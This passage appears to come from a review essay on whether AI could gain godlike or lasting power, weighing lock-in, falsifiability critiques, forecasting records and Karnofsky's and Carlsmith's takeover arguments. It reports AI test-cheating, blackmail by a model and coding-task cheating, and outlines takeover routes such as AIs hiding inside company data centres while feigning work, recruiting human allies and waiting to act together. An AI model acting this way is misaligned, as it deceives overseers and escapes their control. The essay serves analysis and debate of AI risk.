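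Results from ordinary work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, compared with 23% and 13% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used company data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Faisal reports that Naam's estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

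Holding power also takes far more reliability than a 50% horizon measures. An AI with a 99.9% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake each week would have only about a 0.5% chance of lasting a century.

Supporters of the lock-in argument have a good reply to some of this. Their institution would reset its AI systems often and divide the work into a long series of shorter jobs, each checked by other systems, so no single system would have to work for a century. Honesty then matters more than the time horizon, because a system that cheats to pass a test is a poor choice to guard someone else's goals for a million years. The recent evidence on honesty is discouraging. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks so much that its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success.

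### Lock-in without a plan

Some newer research studies kinds of lock-in that could happen sooner and less deliberately. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues studied a feedback loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then train on what those users write. They looked for a loss of variety in ideas, both in simulations and in records of real conversations with ChatGPT. The real conversations showed sudden and lasting drops in variety after the release of new models. This fits the hypothesis, but the mix of users and topics may also have changed at those times, and a loss of variety over months does not show that beliefs would last for centuries.

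*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might gain power in the first place, which *AGI and Lock-in* mostly left out. One danger they describe is that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate has stopped coups in the past. A group that seized power this way might make its rule more secure a few decades at a time, without needing to plan for the far future. Finnveden and colleagues think a very stable institution could develop like this.

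People might also hand over power willingly. In his December 2026 newsletter *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz opposes giving the future to AI but expects strong pressure to do so once a superintelligence exists, because the known alternatives all look worse in some way. Whether this led to lock-in would depend on whether people could later take the power back.

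## Whether the idea can be tested, and whether warnings about AI depend on it

Critics say that most claims about godlike AI are as hard to check as a prediction that an AI will keep control of the world for a million years. If the critics are right, the claims could still be true, but nobody would have good grounds for confidence in them. Warnings about AI may not need such claims, since a system could be very dangerous without being godlike.

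### Assumptions in the academic literature

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in academic papers about AI escaping human control. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scholarly work, for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 papers and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that didn't meet their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

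They found four assumptions that often went unexamined:

- Progress in AI is a contest with humans. Many papers treat victories in games and high scores on standard tests as steps towards beating people at everything.
- Better algorithms will eventually produce a mind. A considerable proportion of the papers define uncontrollable AI by consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, though whether a computer can have these is an old and unsettled dispute.
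- The risk can be calculated. One paper, for example, puts the chance of AGI within a few years at 5%. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers give guesses an air of precision.
- AI develops by itself. Almost no paper discusses the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritize. Their point about chips and infrastructure is the most useful, because a system's power depends heavily on both. The point about consciousness matters less outside these papers, because a chess program can win without being conscious and the main arguments that AI could gain power don't require AI to be conscious.

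The review has several weaknesses. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the two databases leave out many publications, and that critics of the idea seem to publish elsewhere. So do many supporters, who often write books, reports and blog posts. The review mostly uses words like "many" to describe how common an assumption is, so a reader can't tell whether it appears in 20 papers or 60. An assumption may also be true even if a paper leaves it unstated.

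The review's account of the politics is doubtful too. It names the investor Marc Andreessen among those whose ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk into US policymaking. But according to Brennan in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Andreessen opposes slowing AI down and thinks people who push for delay are responsible for deaths.

### "A smarter mind would find a way"

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's case for catastrophe fails this test because it explains each new result afterwards and never makes a clear prediction. The three run Mechanize, an AI company whose work critics say will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

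The reply that "a smarter mind would find a way" is hard to falsify because it doesn't specify the method. A critic might show that one method would fail, for instance because tiny self-copying machines would take decades of experiments to develop. A supporter can then suggest another method, or say that the AI would use one no human could think of. Nobody can list every possible method, so no number of failures refutes the claim. The reply also doesn't specify a level of intelligence, so if one AI fails, a supporter can say that a smarter one would have succeeded.

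The claim becomes testable once someone specifies the system, the goal, the resources and the deadline. For example, a drug company could test whether a particular model, using only published data, can design a molecule that works the first time anyone makes it. The table suggests results that would count against each of the godlike powers.

| Power | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
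| Observing | More data and better models stop reducing the number of false alarms |
| Predicting | AI forecasters stay near the best human scores for years while AI improves at other tasks |
| Persuading | Newer models are no more persuasive than older ones, or people with AI advisers resist them easily |
| Inventing | Newer models need as many experiments per discovery as older ones did |
| Acting on the past | None, since nobody could observe the influence, though the theory behind it may be faulty |
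| Holding the future | Copies of an AI give different rulings when the same question comes with a different summary |

It may soon become clear whether AI can forecast events far better than people. Astral Codex Ten predicts that within a year or two, AI forecasters will either level off near the best human forecasters or move far ahead of them.

Such a result wouldn't refute the claim about a much more capable future system, but it should change how likely people think it is. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that forecasting has a lot of headroom. They think a long plateau near the human level has a 10% chance if the headroom exists and a 90% chance if it doesn't. If the plateau happens, their 50% should fall to 10%. A supporter who says a plateau is equally likely either way can't cite rapid progress in forecasting as evidence of headroom, because that progress would be equally likely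 either way too.

#### Friendly behaviour as evidence

A similar dispute concerns AI systems that behave well. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that this reasoning would make any behaviour suspicious. In their example, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

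People trust the colleague partly because they have long experience of colleagues, and almost none turn out to be poisoners. They have no such experience with AI systems that could overpower humanity. The optimistic claim that a superintelligence built with today's methods would be safe is also untested, so there is good reason to doubt anyone who is very confident either way.

Still, anyone who holds that an AI's good behaviour reveals little should say what would reveal more. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some bad behaviour as a sign of alien motives, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by an earlier Claude model, and antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues object that all of it is rare and recognisably human. It hardly matters for safety whether a blackmailer's motives are human or alien. But occasional failures are far from enough to support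 Yudkowsky and Soares's further claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours.

### The pull of the "god scenario"

People can believe an idea easily even when it is hard to test. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) describes becoming preoccupied with the sudden arrival of a superintelligence that would have complete power over humanity. If asked, he would have put its probability well below 50%, but other possibilities, such as slow progress or people staying in control, felt much less real to him.

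He gives several reasons. He liked science fiction, valued intelligence highly and had first met the idea in a very engaging blog post. His profession had accustomed him to worrying about unlikely but serious threats. Famous people such as Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking were also worried. The idea terrified him at first, but it also excited him, the way Superman's powers excite an audience.

Research on AI safety as a problem of international cooperation gradually weakened the idea's hold on him, because it made him think about other scenarios in detail. He now thinks the most likely outcome, and the one that worries him most, is that several world powers get advanced AI at about the same time and keep control of it. In that case, today's institutions and their problems would largely survive.

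This is one person's account of his own mind, so it can't show how common the experience is. Wulfsohn says he has no basis for concluding that it has led others into bad decisions, and he still thinks the god scenario is possible. His account does show how someone can give sensible probabilities when asked and still spend nearly all their time on one possibility. A commenter on the essay said that most people working on AI risk no longer believed in an extreme version of the scenario, while many on the edges of the field didn't realise this.

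### Religious and political explanations

Some scholars explain the idea's appeal by what it does for the people who hold it. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Beth Singler treats expectations about the Singularity as implicit religion, a secular commitment with some of the features of a faith. One example is the basilisk's resemblance to Pascal's wager. Singler finds it significant that these expectations arose among people who openly look down on religion. Barnett and colleagues also call Yudkowsky and Soares's approach theology, but they are referring to its method of reasoning at length about ultrapowerful beings that nobody has observed.

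Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, see the idea of superintelligence as part of a political ideology. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements popular in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Ideas in these movements include hopes for enhanced humans, settlements in space and superhuman machines, and the view that effects on the far future matter enormously. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces the drive to build AGI to twentieth-century eugenics. It argues that the resulting systems concentrate power, and that their builders use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

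James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a related case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema. He calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that when executives warn about a dangerous technology while racing to build it, they come to seem the only people able to manage it. He also argues that governments neglect harm that AI already does, such as software that times warehouse workers' movements and dismisses those who fall behind. He grants that Bostrom's work is rigorous in its way, and that abstract reasoning about superintelligence has clarified some questions of control.

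As one example, O'Sullivan cites a US executive order that put its heaviest duties on the developers of very large models, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. O'Sullivan's complaint about priorities doesn't depend on the order, and it could be fair even if superintelligence is coming.

None of this shows that the idea is false. People can profit from fear of a real danger, as companies that sell smoke alarms do. Brennan replies to Torres that seeking meaning in improving the world doesn't make a movement a religion, and that their real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might drive people extinct within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy, and someone who doesn't think so will have the opposite priorities.

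When the only evidence for a claim is someone's word, that person's motives matter. It is reasonable to discount such a claim when the head of an AI company says that superintelligence is near, or when a company selling AI says that there is little to fear. But readers can check an argument with stated premises, whoever makes it.

Gebru and Torres also argue, in the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. People test a bridge or a drug for a particular use, but a system meant to do everything has no such use. The difficulty is real, but it supports caution as much as scepticism. Brennan notes that Torres favours halting AI research, perhaps permanently, and that Yudkowsky, who disagrees with Torres about almost everything else, wants to pause it indefinitely.

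### Sceptical forecasts have also failed

O'Sullivan remarks that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, and that the date keeps slipping. Recent forecasts, however, have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

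| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
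| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, so the average forecasts for the two tests were even further out. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and in November AI helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given a 7% chance of any such solution by the end of 2027.

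Todd attributes part of his error to the shape of the curve that test scores follow. He says that on many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next time will therefore predict far too low a score.

Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on most of the other tests. The only large miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

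This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AI will not manage some intellectual task for decades, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could gain godlike powers. The forecasters underestimated test scores and sales, but they were about right on how little the wider economy would change. Economic change is closer than test scores or sales to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by power, which is the ability to change one's environment.

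### Danger without godlike powers

A reader of Wulfsohn's essay suggested several catastrophes that wouldn't require a godlike AI. Robot weapons might undermine nuclear deterrence, an AI arms race might lead to war, or society might change so fast that it fell apart. People could start any of these themselves. Two well-known arguments concern AI systems that turn against people without having godlike powers.

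#### Karnofsky's population of AIs

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He assumes each system can do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that these systems want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with each other. He leaves why they would want this to other posts.

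The number of copies is so large because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Suppose that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy uses 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so a copy uses about 3.2 × 10^21 operations a year. The computers that trained the model could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies, equal to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

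The estimate depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. Todd lists giving models more computing while they work on a problem as one of the main causes of recent progress. If this meant that each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, there would be only about three million copies. That is still more than all US military personnel, including reserves, but no longer close to the world's population.

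Karnofsky thinks the AIs could find a safe base before people responded by switching off the servers. They might persuade or pay human allies to rent buildings and servers for them, or break into a company's systems and pretend to be doing its work. They might also make a deal with a government. From such a base, they could build weapons or take over other people's.

#### Carlsmith's six premises

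The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more complete argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) because he also addresses motive. He puts less emphasis than some earlier writers on recursive self-improvement, a very rapid rise in capability or one actor dominating the world. The AI in his argument has to make plans, understand its situation and have "advanced capability", which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes as outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as science, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.

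Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, for the years up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
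| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Godlike powers matter most to the fifth premise. The total would rise to about 13% if such systems were certain to win once they sought power on this scale, and fall to about 1.3% if they had only a 10% chance. Even 1.3% would be alarming for a risk to everyone alive.

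The numbers are judgements, and Bareis and colleagues' complaint about false precision applies to them. The report's reviewers gave estimates from under one in a million (David Thorstad) to over 75% (Nate Soares). Dividing an argument into many steps can also make its conclusion look unlikely. Six premises that are each 90% likely give the conclusion a probability of only 53%, and people often hesitate to assign any premise more than 90%. The probabilities are more useful for showing where people disagree than for measuring the risk.

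#### Powers that each argument needs

The table compares Karnofsky's and Carlsmith's arguments with Bostrom's picture of a single superintelligence that takes control.

| Power | Bostrom's superintelligence | Karnofsky's many AIs | Carlsmith's power-seeking AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Hacks computers across the world | Ordinary hacking and spying by many copies | Not specified |
| Predicting | Makes plans that people can't imagine | Plans as well as a capable person | Above the best people if strategy is its strength |
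| Persuading | Manipulates people psychologically | Recruits some allies, partly with money or threats | Above the best people if persuasion is its strength |
| Inventing | Quickly designs overwhelming weapons | Human-level research in enormous quantity | Above the best people if science is its strength |
| Acting on the past | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Holding the future | Becomes a singleton | The AIs together keep people from regaining control | People never regain control, whether one AI rules or many |

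Karnofsky's and Carlsmith's arguments don't require a system that watches everyone, foresees events in detail or invents without experiments. But both require the AIs' victory to last, so they still depend on part of the claim about the far future. Karnofsky's argument also relies on many AIs cooperating closely rather than on great intelligence, and nobody has shown that hundreds of millions of AIs would cooperate against people.

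### Objections to the weaker arguments

#### Electricity and supply chains

AI systems run on hardware that people build, power and repair. Today's chips use about 10^−12 joules per operation, so a copy that performs 10^14 operations a second needs about 100 watts. Three hundred million copies would need 30 gigawatts, the output of about 30 large nuclear reactors. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs might hide in a small space, perhaps underground. With today's chips, even a million copies would draw 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes, and would need cooling. A base on that scale would be hard to hide. It is more plausible that the AIs would stay in a company's own data centre and pretend to work for it, because the company would expect them to use that much electricity.

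The AIs would also need replacement chips. The factories that make the most advanced ones rely on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which has thousands of suppliers. AIs that killed everyone before they had robots to do all this work would soon break down. This is a strong objection to stories of sudden extinction, but a weaker one to a gradual loss of control, because AIs could keep people working, as conquerors usually have, or pay them if they had money.

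#### Defenders with AI of their own

Governments and companies would have AI too, and could use it to find intruders and repair weaknesses. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about technology. He thinks this answer fails if the defenders' AIs have goals that conflict with people's and join the attack.

The risk of catastrophe therefore depends heavily on whether different systems would fail together. Suppose that ten companies each have a 10% chance of building an AI that turns against people. If their failures are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one does, but only a one in ten billion chance that all ten do. Having many developers then raises the risk if a single hostile system is enough for a catastrophe, but greatly lowers it if most systems have to join in. Real failures wouldn't be independent, because companies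 use similar methods and data and often copy each other.

*The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, an online discussion, argues that building one trustworthy AI isn't enough, because each later AI must also be trustworthy or the earlier ones must be able to stop it. Their ability to stop it depends on whether attack or defence is easier. An attacker using an engineered virus, for example, needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect billions of people.

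#### Gradual adoption

If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will have time to notice problems. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people will get only one try, because a safety method has to work the first time an AI is strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI systems will spend time in the wide range between helpless and unstoppable, where people can see what goes wrong and correct it. Microsoft is in that range, because it would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. Developers have already made chatbots much more obedient by releasing them, finding faults and fixing them in the next version.

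In Karnofsky's scenario, however, the AIs gain their position through gradual adoption. Companies put them in charge of more and more work because it is profitable, until AIs operate vehicles, factories and military drones. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. Karnofsky compares this to a civil war, which can break out very quickly despite warning signs.

Extra time therefore helps only if developers can learn from problems in weaker systems how stronger ones will behave. They can check part of this now by recording whether a fault fixed in one model returns in the next, especially when the new model has more freedom to act. It would support Barnett and colleagues' confidence in gradual correction if faults usually stay fixed, but the warnings would deserve more weight if faults keep returning in forms that are harder to detect, whether or not anyone ever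 builds a godlike machine.
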